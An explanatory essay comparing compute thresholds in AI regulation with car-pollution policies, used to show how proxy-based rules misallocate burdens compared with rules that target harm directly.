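# Compute thresholds as proxies for AI risk, compared with rules that target harm directly

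## Why rules use proxies, and how a proxy can fail

In regulation, a proxy is a measurable quantity that a rule uses in place of the harm it aims to reduce. For example, a yearly car ownership tax meant to make the air cleaner is charged per car, regardless of how much each car pollutes. Similarly, several recent laws on artificial intelligence (AI) place safety duties on the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. These laws identify frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them, regardless of what the models can do or what anyone has done with them. Economists have measured how much is lost by using a proxy in the case of cars. AI laws have used proxies of this kind only since 2023.

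### Harm that falls on other people

An externality is a cost or benefit that an activity places on people who take no part in it. When someone drives, for example, people who live along the road breathe the fumes. Because drivers don't pay for that harm, they make some trips that wouldn't be worth making if they did. In the 1920s the economist Arthur Pigou proposed taxing such an activity at exactly the damage that one more unit of it does. If a litre of fuel does 20 cents of damage to other people, the tax is 20 cents, and drivers decide for themselves which trips to give up. Pigou's tax is the purest kind of direct rule, meaning a rule whose charge or duty depends on the harm, or on a measurement of the hazard, rather than on a proxy.

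Few policies target harm directly. Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues (2018), in *The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies*, attribute this to administration, technology and politics. The damage from a tonne of sulfur dioxide depends on the weather and on how many people live downwind, but the rules count only tonnes. Traffic jams cluster in a few hours of the day, but most road tolls vary little by time of day. A cigarette harms bystanders more in a crowded room than in an open field, but the tax is the same.

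Harm can be expensive to measure, and some of it appears too late to trigger a rule meant to prevent it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that tying AI rules to dangerous capabilities would be more direct, but that people often learn what a system can do only after its developer has trained or even released it. Experts may also disagree about where the harm lies. The position paper *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds no scientific consensus on whether the amount of computation is a sensible basis for rules. Some researchers favour it, some reject it, and others would accept it only alongside closer measures of risk. According to the paper, regulators can measure training computation reliably, but it may track risk badly, while figures on how people use a model after release may track risk well but are hard to get.

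### The pilot's sixtieth birthday

The legal scholar Diver, in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), uses an example that needs no technical knowledge. United States regulations at the time barred anyone from flying a commercial airliner after turning 60. The purpose, as Diver reconstructs it, was to retire pilots once the expected cost of the accidents they might cause exceeded the cost of replacing them. Diver compares three ways of writing such a rule:

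- No one may fly after a sixtieth birthday.
- No one may fly who poses an unreasonable risk of an accident.
- No one may fly whose age, blood pressure, eyesight, flying hours and other readings fall in certain cells of a set of tables.

The birthday rule is easy to understand, and enforcing it takes one document. It also grounds many pilots who fly safely. This is over-coverage: the rule applies to someone (or, in other settings, to a model, product or firm) that poses little of the harm in question. The rule does not ground a 52-year-old with a failing heart, which is under-coverage. This mismatch leads to misallocated burden. The healthy 61-year-old loses a salary and the airline pays to train a replacement, while the dangerous 52-year-old bears none of the burden.

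Changing the age limit does not fix this. Lowering it to 55 would remove more unsafe pilots but also more safe ones, and raising it to 65 would remove fewer of both. Only a measure that tracks the risk more closely can reduce both errors at once, and such a measure is harder to apply.

The direct version can also fail, because two examiners can look at the same pilot and disagree about what "unreasonable" means. A rule that matches its purpose on paper may therefore miss it in practice. *Regulation by generalization* (Schauer and Zeckhauser, 2007) defends proxies outright and points out that most law already uses them. The law forbids driving through a red light whether or not a car is coming, and driving above a set blood-alcohol level whether or not the driver is impaired. The paper also gives rough numbers for the extra error. Suppose courts convict only when they are 99% sure of the facts,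 and 99% of the people who do the forbidden thing are actually doing something wrong. The chance that a convicted person did nothing wrong is then just under 2% (1 − 0.99 × 0.99), compared with 1% under a direct rule. Whether the extra percentage point matters depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, and on how many wrongdoers the direct rule would let go for lack of proof.

A proxy's errors have to be weighed against the errors and expense of the direct rule that would replace it. Diver argues that bright lines suit agencies with many small cases, because arguing each one would be more expensive than tolerating the mistakes, and that flexible or intricate rules do better where a misclassification would do serious damage. Frontier AI looks more like the second situation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* predicts that only a few companies will be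 capable of frontier training runs, once or twice a year each, and a missed danger could be grave. Diver's reasoning therefore favours examining the models themselves, provided that someone knows how to do it and can do it in time.

### Charge, line and filter

How much a bad fit matters also depends on the job that the proxy does.

A charge can be based on a proxy, so that the amount owed rises with the quantity counted. The errors then vary in size, and one driver may pay a little too much while another pays far too little. Jacobsen and colleagues show that, under certain conditions on demand, the loss to society grows with the sum of the squared errors, so a few large errors are worse than many small ones. Under the same conditions, the R-squared of a simple regression gives the share of the ideal tax's benefit that a charge on the proxy can achieve.

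A proxy can instead set a line above which duties apply, as the sixtieth birthday does. A line creates a notch, a point at which a small change in the regulated quantity makes obligations jump. If two nearly identical products fall on either side of the line, only the one above it faces the duties, and they are the same duties that apply to a product a hundred times further up. Anyone slightly above the line also has a reason to drop below it.

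A proxy can also serve as a filter, where crossing the line triggers a closer look and the findings determine what happens next. Schauer and Zeckhauser describe the rule that travellers entering or leaving the United States with more than $10,000 in cash must report it. Carrying that much cash is legal, but people who do so are more likely than other travellers to be laundering money. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives two more examples. The European Union (EU) requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess the systemic risks they create, and the US Environmental Protection Agency begins a full ecological assessment only after a contaminant's concentration passes a set level.

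A filter that covers too much leads the regulator to examine a firm unnecessarily, after which it can let the firm go. Covering too little can be a permanent error, because nobody examines what the filter missed. This is a reason to set a filter's threshold fairly low and a threshold that triggers heavy duties fairly high. Heim and Koessler compatibly argue that the cruder a proxy is, the less burdensome and less final its requirements should be. They defend using compute as an "initial filter" but reject using it to decide which safety measures a developer must take. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, takes the same position.

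Actual laws don't fit neatly into these categories. Under the EU's AI Act, crossing the compute threshold triggers duties at once, including cybersecurity. But according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer above the threshold may argue that its model is not dangerous, and the Commission may designate a model below it. The strength of the objection that such a law misallocates burdens depends on how often these options are used.

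### What a compute threshold counts

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts as the model processes data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Multiplying two decimal numbers is one such operation. A compute threshold is a level of training compute above which a law presumes risk or imposes duties.

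The total is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which engineers give in operations per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. In an example from Heim and Koessler, Nvidia's A100 chip is rated at 312 trillion operations per second, so a week at that speed comes to about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

For most language models a short formula gives the total:

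**Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

A token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 has a simple origin. As the model reads a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working backwards through the model to decide how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many again, so four more. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

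6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

About 33,000 A100 chips running at full rated speed would do that much computation in a week. Real training runs fall well short of full speed, so they would need more chips.

The formula is a decent approximation. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) compared it with a fuller count for three sizes of Llama 2, a family of language models from Meta, and the fuller count was 12% to 20% higher. The gap was largest for the 70-billion-parameter version, and the same correction would raise the worked example to about 7.6 × 10^24. Some newer designs, called mixture-of-experts models, use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) finds that the formula still works for these if one counts only the active parameters. A model with 700 billion parameters, of which 70 billion are active, therefore has about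 the same training compute as the model above on the same text, although it is ten times the size. As a result, the models that count as large under a law based on parameters can differ from those that count as large under a law based on operations.

The European Commission (2025) gives the same formula in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, along with a hardware-based method that multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Developers may use any method that they judge accurate to within 30%. This tolerance matters only for models near a threshold, where it can determine whether a model counts as above it.

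A model's compute total also depends on which operations are counted. The European Commission includes the computation used to generate private synthetic training data, even samples that the developer discards. But when a smaller model learns from a "parent" model, a technique called distillation, the Commission excludes the computation used to train the parent. The smaller model can therefore get much of its ability from computation that its own total leaves out.

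Training compute is easier to measure than most quantities a regulator might want to know. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and the company that rents out the chips can check it without seeing the model. Compute also tracks spending. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, assuming a price they acknowledge is optimistic. A high threshold therefore exempts universities and small firms, though it will exempt fewer of them as chips get cheaper.

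### From compute to harm

Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to be more hazardous, meaning that they can do more things that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks. The harm occurs when someone misuses the model or when it fails in a setting that matters. A compute threshold targets the first of these steps to influence the last, but each step predicts the next imperfectly. For this reason, Heim and Koessler, who support such thresholds, call compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

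The best-established regularities linking compute to capability are scaling laws, which relate compute to a model's average prediction error. That error falls smoothly as compute grows, but performance on particular tasks can jump. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when scores rose abruptly. Better algorithms achieve the same ability with less compute. A model may also do better when it uses more compute to answer a question. *Beyond Training* (2026), which reviews existing threshold regimes, finds none that imposes a duty based on compute used this way.

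How hazardous a capability is depends on what it is used for. Researchers once set MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that had been avoiding toxic molecules, to look for the most toxic ones instead, and it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. Such specialised tools can need very little compute. *Small models, big threats* (2026) finds that existing compute limits leave room for several kinds of harmful campaign, but that lowering the limits far enough to stop them would also catch call-centre transcription, spam filters and protein research. As with the pilots' age limit, moving the threshold to reduce under-coverage increases over-coverage.

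Whether a hazard ends in harm depends largely on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it, whether it helps defenders more than attackers, and how well institutions cope. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that compute predicts risk poorly because it does not reflect how models are distributed and adopted. For example, two models trained with the same amount of compute pose different risks if one stays inside a laboratory and a million people download the other.

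Each imperfect link weakens the correlation between compute and harm. As an invented example, if each of the three links had a correlation of 0.8, which most social scientists would consider strong, and the errors at each link were independent, the correlation between compute and harm would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. Compute would then account for only about a quarter of the variation in harm. A rule based on testing a model's dangerous abilities avoids the first two links. A rule that makes a developer pay for damage avoids all three, but it can be applied only after the damage has occurred.

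Compute thresholds may misplace costs and coverage, as rules on cars have done, but this is harder to check. For cars, economists can compare the proxy with the pollution from thousands of vehicles. The gravest harms that AI laws address are rare or have not happened yet, so the evidence for AI has to come from the separate links between compute and harm, and from what the laws have caught and missed so far.

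## Rules on car ownership in place of emissions

Many rules meant to cut pollution from cars depend on whether someone owns a car, or which car, and ignore how much it emits in use. The evidence that such rules are badly aimed comes from several studies, each of one kind of rule, so it shows what particular rules cost better than how common they are. More of this evidence concerns pollutants that harm people nearby, such as nitrogen oxides and carbon monoxide, than carbon dioxide (CO2), which warms the climate, and the same rule can be a better proxy for one kind of pollution than for the other.

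Governments disagree about how heavily to tax the car itself. *Reforming the Taxation of Vehicle Use and Ownership* (2015) contrasts Denmark, where purchase taxes could exceed the price of the car, with Sweden, which had no purchase tax.

### What a charge per car leaves out

The harm from a car's exhaust over a year is the product of three quantities:

**Yearly harm = distance driven × emissions per kilometre × harm per gram emitted**

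A flat ownership charge does not depend on how much a car emits. Suppose two people own identical cars that emit 150 grams of CO2 per kilometre, and each pays a yearly tax of €300. One drives 3,000 km a year and emits 0.45 tonnes, which works out to about €667 per tonne. The other drives 30,000 km and emits 4.5 tonnes, or about €67 per tonne. Neither can lower the tax by driving less. A fuel tax would charge the second owner ten times as much as the first.

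The only way to avoid a charge on car ownership is not to own a car. The people most likely to give up their cars are those who benefit least from them, often because they drive the least. A charge that removes a tenth of the cars will therefore tend to remove less than a tenth of the exhaust.

A charge that varies with the model or age of the car can reflect the second quantity, emissions per kilometre. The third is simple for CO2, because a gram does the same damage wherever a car emits it, but very hard for local pollutants, because their damage depends on weather and population. Hart, Kyriakopoulou and Lu (2024), in *Urban Transport Policies and Net Zero Emissions in the European Union*, point out that neither fuel use nor distance is a good stand-in for emissions, because cars differ so much in what they emit per litre and per kilometre.

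Regulators can thus target CO2 almost directly, if voters will accept the rule, but they have to choose among proxies for local air pollution. Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues (2023), in *Regulating Untaxable Externalities*, believe that no government has taxed the air pollution from individual vehicles. Roadside infrared sensors give inaccurate readings for individual cars, and owners find ways around scheduled tests when a large bill depends on the result.

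### Mexico City's weekly ban

In 1989 Mexico City banned most cars from the road one weekday a week, from 5 a.m. to 10 p.m. The last digit of the licence plate determined the day, so cars with plates ending in 5 or 6 were banned on Mondays. The programme, Hoy No Circula ("today it does not circulate"), covered 2.3 million vehicles, or about 460,000 each weekday.

Davis (2008), in *The Effect of Driving Restrictions on Air Quality in Mexico City*, examined frequent readings from the city's monitoring stations and found no evidence that the air had improved, regardless of the pollutant or method of analysis. A summary in the magazine *Resources* adds that pollution at weekends and late at night rose relative to weekdays, which is consistent with drivers moving trips to hours the ban did not cover.

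The ban applied to each license plate, so a driver could get a second car whose plate was banned on a different day and drive all week. Davis found that the number of vehicles in circulation rose. Most of the added cars were used cars from other parts of Mexico, and they tended to pollute heavily. Other people took taxis, which were exempt from the ban. The city had more than 100,000 taxis, mostly Volkswagen Beetles, and they were among the dirtiest vehicles on the road.

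As a result, the owner of a single clean car lost a day's driving each week, while a household that could afford an old second car kept all its trips and added to the pollution. Davis roughly estimates that the inconvenience cost vehicle owners over $300 million a year, or about $130 each.

In 2008 Mexico City extended its driving ban to Saturdays, which was supposed to cut pollution by around 15%. Quartz reported that a later study in *Scientific Reports* found little evidence of improvement. Mexico City shows how such a rule can fail, but bans elsewhere have had mixed results, and Beijing's appear to have reduced pollution.

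A driving ban can also be based on a car's age, which is a better proxy for its emissions than the last digit of its plate. Barahona, Gallego and Montero (2019) study restrictions on older cars, which drivers can't avoid by buying an old second car. Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues cite this work among studies that find large social gains from policies that get old vehicles scrapped. They estimate that a ban on old vehicles becomes worth its cost at age 14 in US metropolitan areas but only at age 26 elsewhere. A single national age limit would be too lax in cities or too strict in the countryside, because it doesn't account for how many people breathe the fumes.

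### Registration fees that fall as cars get dirtier

Most US states and many local governments charge owners each year to keep a vehicle registered, and some of these charges depend on the vehicle's value or age. Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues compared the rates with pollution measurements, including 65 million test records from used vehicles. They found that the owner of an 18-year-old vehicle pays about $40 a year less than the owner of a 4-year-old one, although the older vehicle does about $700 a year more damage through air pollution.

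Old vehicles are dirtier because manufacturers built them to weaker exhaust standards and their catalytic converters and other controls have worn out. Neither matters much for CO2, because cars have no equipment to remove it. In Colorado, vehicles more than 15 years old produced 30% to 50% of the fleet's air pollution but only about 10% of its CO2. A fee that rose with a vehicle's age would therefore be a good proxy for smog but a poor one for climate damage.

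To see what better fees would achieve, the economists modeled the US vehicle market over the 20 years from 2000, with more than 500 types of vehicle. In the model, owners decide whether to repair or scrap a vehicle, and buyers choose between new and used ones.

| Fee in the model | Change in social welfare | Change in carbon monoxide | Change in nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly fee equal to the damage typical of the vehicle's age and type | +$322 billion | −42% | −25% |
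| The same pattern, with no net revenue for the government | +$230 billion | −33% | −16% |
| The same yearly fee for every vehicle | +$18 billion | −2% | −1% |
| One charge on new vehicles, equal to their lifetime damage | −$20 billion | +2% | about 0 |

A flat fee removes the discount for dirty vehicles, which alone is worth only $18 billion. This is best compared with the $230 billion in the second row, because neither scheme raises extra money overall. The difference comes from matching the fee to the damage. The scheme in the first row gains more because it also makes vehicles more expensive on average, which shrinks the fleet. It brings in about $1.2 trillion.

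The last row is surprising because the charge tracks pollution quite well for each vehicle it covers. But it covers only new vehicles, and those already on the road cause most of the damage. The charge averages about $4,500 and at first cuts sales of new vehicles by more than a quarter. Used vehicles then become more valuable, so owners repair old ones they would otherwise have scrapped, which economists call the Gruenspecht effect.

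The best fee in the table is still a proxy, because it is the same for two cars of the same age and type however far their owners drive. It works mainly by getting the worst vehicles scrapped. In the model, with fees above $2,000 a year for vehicles over 20 years old, owners scrap half of all 20-year-old vehicles and 90% of 25-year-old ones. Adding distance would tie the fee more closely to the harm, but owners can tamper with an odometer, unlike a car's age. Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues know of no US fee based directly on the odometer.

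### Paying people to buy electric cars

A purchase subsidy, like an ownership charge, takes no account of how much the car is driven. In 2022 the US tax credit for electric cars was worth up to $7,500. Ashley Nunes, a Harvard research fellow who had led a study of the credit, told the news site Streetsblog USA that year that a buyer could keep the money even if the electric car sat in the garage for years while the household drove its petrol car.

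Making an electric car emits more than making a comparable petrol car, mostly because of the battery. Some carmakers put the difference at about 70%. The electric car makes up the difference as its owner drives it in place of a petrol one. In a model by Nunes and two co-authors, this takes between 28,069 and 68,160 miles (about 45,000 to 110,000 km). The lower figure applies if the household would otherwise have bought a new petrol car. The higher figure applies if it would have kept driving a petrol car it already had, because the emissions from making that car have already occurred.

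The time this takes depends on how much the household drives the car. At the higher figure, it takes about 6.6 years for an electric car that replaces a household's only car, and about 10.5 years for one that replaces a second car, which people drive less. American buyers keep a new car for about 6.6 years on average. Streetsblog USA also cites a 2021 California study in which electric cars covered only about 5,000 miles a year. At that rate, reaching the higher figure would take more than 13 years.

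These results show when a subsidised car fails to offset the emissions from its manufacture, but not what share of subsidised cars fail to do so. If the first owner sells the car before then, a second owner's driving can offset the rest, which is partly why Nunes wants to extend the subsidy to second-hand buyers.

More recent work suggests that the problem is limited to lightly driven cars. CleanTechnica (2026) describes a study of scrapping a working petrol car and replacing it with an electric one. The replacement doesn't make up for its manufacturing emissions if the owner drives less than about 7,054 km a year, or 10,794 km for a truck. The study's average case is around 20,000 km. The California figure of about 8,000 km is above the limit for a car but below the limit for a truck. Efficient hybrids are also poor candidates for replacement, but a subsidy that ignores the old vehicle pays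 just as much to replace one.

The buyers a subsidy persuades may also be better targets than Nunes feared. *Which Green Technology to Subsidize?* (2026) simulates subsidies in South Korea's 2023 car market. A subsidy for hybrids raised their market share by 2.1 percentage points among people who drove 40 to 60 km a day, and by 1.2 points among those who drove less than 20 km. A subsidy for fully electric cars also had more effect on people who drove more, which makes sense because they save more on fuel. The simulation doesn't settle how Americans use a second car, but it is evidence against assuming that subsidies mainly attract people who will rarely drive the car.

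Hart and colleagues argue that subsidies for buying electric cars encourage people to own too many cars and drive them too far, and do little to get petrol cars off the road. If higher fuel taxes are politically impossible, they would prefer to penalise the purchase of polluting cars and pay owners to scrap them.

### Who bears the burden

On average, car taxes seem to fall most heavily on the rich. The campaign group Transport & Environment uses Dutch data in *The car is a luxury for many and unaffordable for some* to show that the top fifth of earners spend more than six times as much on cars as the bottom fifth, and a larger share of their income. The group concludes that governments should raise car taxes and give separate support to the roughly 5% of Dutch households that struggle to pay for transport.

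Households with the same income can face very different bills, though. *When carbon pricing looks progressive for the wrong reason* summarises research on household budgets in 23 European countries, which simulated a carbon price on petrol and diesel, a charge on use rather than ownership. The charge took a larger share of income from poorer households in several richer Western countries, but from richer households in many Eastern countries, largely because many poor households there had no car. Some poor households paid little or nothing, while a smaller group who depended on their cars paid a great deal.

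An ownership charge would also separate households with a car from those without, who would pay nothing. Exempting households without a car is consistent with targeting harm, because they produce no exhaust, but the charge would misallocate the burden among car owners. A carbon price on fuel would charge a commuter who drives 30,000 km a year far more than a pensioner on the same income who drives 3,000, while an ownership charge would treat them alike. Replacing the ownership charge with the fuel charge would therefore match what drivers pay more closely to the harm they cause, but it could be hard on a commuter who has no bus to take.

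The fees that Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues propose raise the same difficulty. Vehicles owned by households with incomes below $10,000 average nearly 12 years old, compared with 7 years for households above $80,000. Under the damage-based fee, payments would rise somewhat more in dollars for richer households, because they own more vehicles, but poorer households would pay a larger share of their income. The government could offset this by dividing the revenue, about $60 billion a year, equally among all households. Poorer neighbourhoods might also gain most from cleaner air, though the economists leave that question open.

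Subsidies can unfairly favor richer households. According to Streetsblog USA, about 80% of the people who used the US electric car credit in 2021 had household incomes above $100,000, compared with about 30% of all Americans. The credit could only reduce tax owed, so a household generally needed an income of at least $66,000 to receive all of it.

### Cheap enforcement and other harms

The main argument for ownership rules is that governments can enforce them. A police officer can check a car's registration by looking at its licence plate. Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues cite figures from California showing that only 1% of vehicles were still unregistered three months after the deadline, and almost none after two years, whereas more than 10% of US drivers have no insurance. Much higher fees would tempt more people to evade them, but compliance is already high. Measuring each car's emissions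 would track the harm more closely but, on present evidence, would be much easier to cheat.

This argument supports collecting a charge through registration. It doesn't support charging every car the same amount, or charging dirty cars less, because registration offices already record each vehicle's age and type.

Ownership rules may also target harms other than exhaust. *Decarbonizing China's private passenger vehicles* (2025) covers the metals that cars need and the emissions from making them, and it recommends licence plate quotas, registration lotteries, and fees that vary with a vehicle's size and energy type. The number of cars is a much better measure of harm from manufacturing than of harm from exhaust, because making a car emits the same amount however far the buyer later drives it.

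Parking is similar, because a car takes up the same space at the kerb whether its owner drives 3,000 km a year or 30,000, and a car that is driven less is parked for more hours. Even if a flat charge is too high for a light driver's exhaust emissions, it may be too low for their parking.

Rules on car ownership are less suited to congestion. Fewer cars should mean less traffic, but the delay a car causes depends on when and where its owner drives it. Hart and colleagues apply the standard economic rule that each market failure generally needs its own policy, and conclude that CO2 and congestion need different charges. Electric cars take up as much road as petrol cars, and Hart and colleagues expect congestion and accidents to become the main concerns of car policy as electric cars replace petrol ones. They recommend charging for road space at prices that reflect where and when people drive.

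## Fuel economy rules and fuel taxes: measuring what a proxy loses

An ownership charge ignores how far people drive and often how much their cars emit per kilometre. Two other common policies track the harm more closely. A fuel economy standard sets carmakers a target for the fuel their new cars burn per kilometre, while what drivers pay under a fuel tax depends on both that rate and the distance driven. The R-squared result in the regression paper by Jacobsen and colleagues measures how much each kind of proxy loses. It requires data on the harm and the proxy but, under some assumptions, not on how buyers react to prices.

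### Why large errors cost so much

Suppose that one type of car does €1,000 of damage to other people over its life, so the ideal tax on it is €1,000. The actual tax is €600, and every €100 off the tax adds one sale. The tax is €400 too low, so four extra people buy the car. The most eager of them would have paid nearly €1,000 in tax, so society loses almost nothing on that sale. It loses almost €400 on the sale to the least eager. The average loss on the four sales is €200, so the total is €800.

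If the tax were only €200 too low, there would be two extra sales with an average loss of €100, or €200 in total. Halving the error cuts the loss to a quarter. A tax that is too high does the same damage by preventing sales that were worth making. Writing *b* for the number of sales that one euro of tax prevents, and *e* for the gap between the tax and the harm:

**Loss = ½ × b × e²**

When there are many types of car, a tax on one shifts sales to others. The full formula therefore has a term for every pair of cars. Each term multiplies the two cars' errors by each other and by the effect of one car's tax on the other's sales. Under conditions described below, these terms only change the size of *b*, and the total loss is ½ × *b* times the sum of the squared errors.

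A government that must tax a proxy can set only a starting amount and a rate per unit of the proxy, so the tax follows a straight line and can't be set separately for each car. The best line minimizes the sum of squared gaps between tax and harm. Ordinary regression finds that line, so the best proxy tax is the regression line of harm on the proxy.

R-squared follows from comparing three policies. The ideal tax has no errors. A uniform charge equal to the average harm has errors whose squares add up to what statisticians call the total sum of squares. The best proxy tax leaves a smaller total, the residual sum of squares. The share of the possible gain that the proxy tax achieves is therefore:

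**(total − residual) ÷ total = R-squared**

The ½ and the *b* cancel, so nobody needs to estimate demand. With an R-squared of 0.3, the proxy achieves 30% of the ideal tax's gain over a uniform charge.

### Four cars

In this invented example, two cars use 5 litres per 100 km and two use 10. One car in each pair travels 100,000 km over its lifetime, and the other travels 300,000 km. The government knows the fuel economy ratings but not the distances. Each charge is expressed in thousands of litres and represents the damage done by burning that much fuel.

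| Car | Litres per 100 km | Lifetime distance (km) | Fuel burned | Best charge on the rating | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 100,000 | 5 | 10 | +5 |
| B | 5 | 300,000 | 15 | 10 | −5 |
| C | 10 | 100,000 | 10 | 20 | +10 |
| D | 10 | 300,000 | 30 | 20 | −10 |

The average car burns 15 thousand litres. A uniform charge of 15 has errors of 10, 0, 5 and −15, whose squares sum to 350. The best charge based on the rating is 10 for the economical cars and 20 for the thirsty ones, and its squared errors sum to 250. R-squared is therefore (350 − 250) ÷ 350, or about 0.29. The charge based on the rating misses over 70% of the possible gain, even though every rating is accurate. It also puts two cars in the wrong order, because B is charged half as much as C although it burns 50% more fuel.

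A charge on distance alone would do better here, with an R-squared of 225/350, or about 0.64. A fuel tax has an R-squared of 1, because the fuel each car burns combines its rating and the distance it is driven.

A flat ownership charge has an R-squared of 0 only because it is the baseline. It can still help, compared with no charge, by making the cost of owning a car reflect the average damage cars do. R-squared leaves out that gain because it measures only how well a policy distinguishes one car from another.

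### What the result assumes

The first assumption is that a tax doesn't change the damage from each product. This fails for cars because a fuel tax discourages driving and encourages people to scrap inefficient cars sooner, while a fuel economy standard does neither. Jacobsen and colleagues therefore treat their figures as upper limits on how much of a fuel tax's benefit a standard can achieve.

The second is that sales and production costs respond linearly to the tax. If they don't, the result is an approximation. The economists tested that approximation on electricity, which becomes much more expensive to generate as power stations approach full capacity. R-squared was within 1% of the simulated gains when they fitted a smooth cost curve, and generally within 10% when they used the jagged costs of actual plants.

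The third condition is that the errors in the tax are unrelated to how strongly a product's sales respond to its own price. If they are related, the best tax comes from a weighted regression that counts the more responsive products more heavily. Close substitutes must also have errors no more alike than other pairs do. R-squared is too high if people switch mainly between cars with similar ratings, because a charge on the rating gives them little reason to choose differently. It is too low if they switch mainly between equally durable cars, because even the ideal tax can't do much to steer them towards others. In simulations of the 1990 car market, R-squared was 0.24, while the true share ranged from 0.19 to 0.27. With patterns of brand and class loyalty taken from earlier research, the true share was 0.22 or 0.23.

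The result also applies only to the best possible charge on a proxy. A real charge may be too low on average or rise too slowly, and either mistake adds to the loss. The result leaves out the cost of running each policy, so if the gain from the ideal tax is small enough, the tax may not be worth collecting. The model also holds the set of products fixed, but carmakers can redesign a car to suit a rule, which may change the proxy while the harm stays the same or gets worse.

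### What a fuel economy rating leaves out

Jacobsen and colleagues needed the lifetime mileage of each model to apply the method to real vehicles. They used about 4 million odometer records from California's Smog Check programme, taking the last reading before each vehicle left the US fleet. They averaged these readings by model because nobody can predict at the time of sale which car will be in a crash.

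For vehicles from model years 1988 to 1992, the R-squared of lifetime fuel use on the fuel economy rating was 0.29, almost the same as in the four-car example. It was 0.18 for cars alone and 0.12 for trucks alone. If each tonne of CO2 does $40 of damage, ideal taxes on the 1990 models would have gained $3.5 billion more than a uniform charge, and the best charge on fuel economy would have gained $0.8 billion more.

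The ideal tax is higher on a more durable car, but it doesn't penalize durability. If one car lasts twice as long as another with the same fuel economy rating, a driver who chooses the less durable one needs two to cover the same distance and pays the tax twice.

More elaborate rules helped only a little. Separate lines for cars and trucks raised R-squared by about 0.01 at most. Adding a vehicle's footprint, roughly the area between its wheels, raised it by up to 0.05. Using length and width separately brought R-squared to between 0.31 and 0.43, depending on the sample, because size is related to how long vehicles last.

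Inaccurate testing mattered much less than leaving out distance driven. US regulators still enforced fuel economy standards with a laboratory test from 1978, although they had introduced a more realistic test for consumer labels in 2008. Switching tests changed a vehicle's estimated lifetime fuel cost by $1,700 on average, with a range of $500 to $4,250. Yet the old ratings predicted the new ones with an R-squared above 0.97, so a regulator who corrected for how much the old test generally overstated fuel economy would lose almost nothing by using it. A rule can therefore work much better with a noisy measure of the right quantity than with an exact measure of only part of it.

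The same paper shows that a sensible-sounding proxy can achieve very little. Electricity costs more to generate when demand is high, so many companies charge more at peak times. In a large market in the eastern United States in 2012, a simple peak price from 2 to 6 p.m. achieved 4% of the gain from prices that follow costs hour by hour. Even a separate price for every combination of hour, weekday and month achieved only 43%.

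### One fuel tax, two kinds of pollution

A fuel tax is almost a direct rule on CO2. Burning a gallon of petrol releases 8.887 kg of CO2, and burning a gallon of diesel releases 10.180 kg (Davis and Knittel 2016, *Are Fuel Economy Standards Regressive?*), regardless of the car's age, its condition or where its owner drives it. At $40 a tonne, the damage from a gallon of petrol is about 36 cents, and the right tax on diesel is about 15% higher. The tax's main omission is the CO2 from building and scrapping the car, which Jacobsen and colleagues put at about 8% of its lifetime emissions.

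Burning a gallon of fuel causes far more local pollution damage in some cars and places than in others, because the damage depends on how well the car's exhaust controls work and how many people live nearby.

Knittel and Sandler (2013), in *The Welfare Impact of Indirect Pigouvian Taxation*, used about 120 million Californian smog tests to see how much this matters for nitrogen oxides, hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide. The dirtiest quarter of vehicles emitted an average of 1.68 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile, and the cleanest quarter 0.16 grams. Emissions varied widely even among 2001 four-door Toyota Corollas tested in 2009.

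A uniform fuel tax works poorly because most vehicles are fairly clean and a few are extremely dirty. If nine cars each do 10 cents of damage per gallon and a tenth does $5, a tax set at the average of 59 cents charges the clean cars nearly six times their damage and the dirty one about an eighth of its damage. In California, a tax equal to the average damage was too high for more than 72% of vehicles.

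Knittel and Sandler also derived a formula for the loss that remains under the best uniform tax. It assumes that damage per mile follows a lognormal distribution, a common model for quantities with a few very large values:

**Share of the loss remaining = 1 − e^(−σ²)**

Here σ² is the variance of the logarithm of damage, a measure of how unequally vehicles pollute, and e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. If all vehicles were equally dirty, σ² would be 0 and the tax would remove the whole loss. In California σ² was about 1.47, so 77% of the loss would remain. A simulation with the actual vehicles gave 70%. The published version, *The Welfare Impact of Second-Best Uniform-Pigouvian Taxation* (2018), also concludes that the best fuel tax removes less than a third of the loss from local pollution.

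These percentages are not R-squared values. They measure the gain compared with having no tax, while R-squared measures the gain beyond a uniform charge.

The result is this poor even though drivers of dirty vehicles react more to fuel prices. When the fuel cost of driving a mile rose by 10%, the quarter of vehicles that emitted the most nitrogen oxides covered about 2.9% fewer miles, while the cleanest quarter hardly changed. This difference made a fuel tax's health benefits per gallon saved about 90% larger than if all drivers had reacted alike. It also justifies a higher tax. For 1998, Knittel and Sandler put the best uniform rate at 86 cents a gallon, compared with average damage of 61 cents. But over the whole period the higher rate reduced the remaining loss only from 73% to 70%, because it overcharged clean vehicles by even more.

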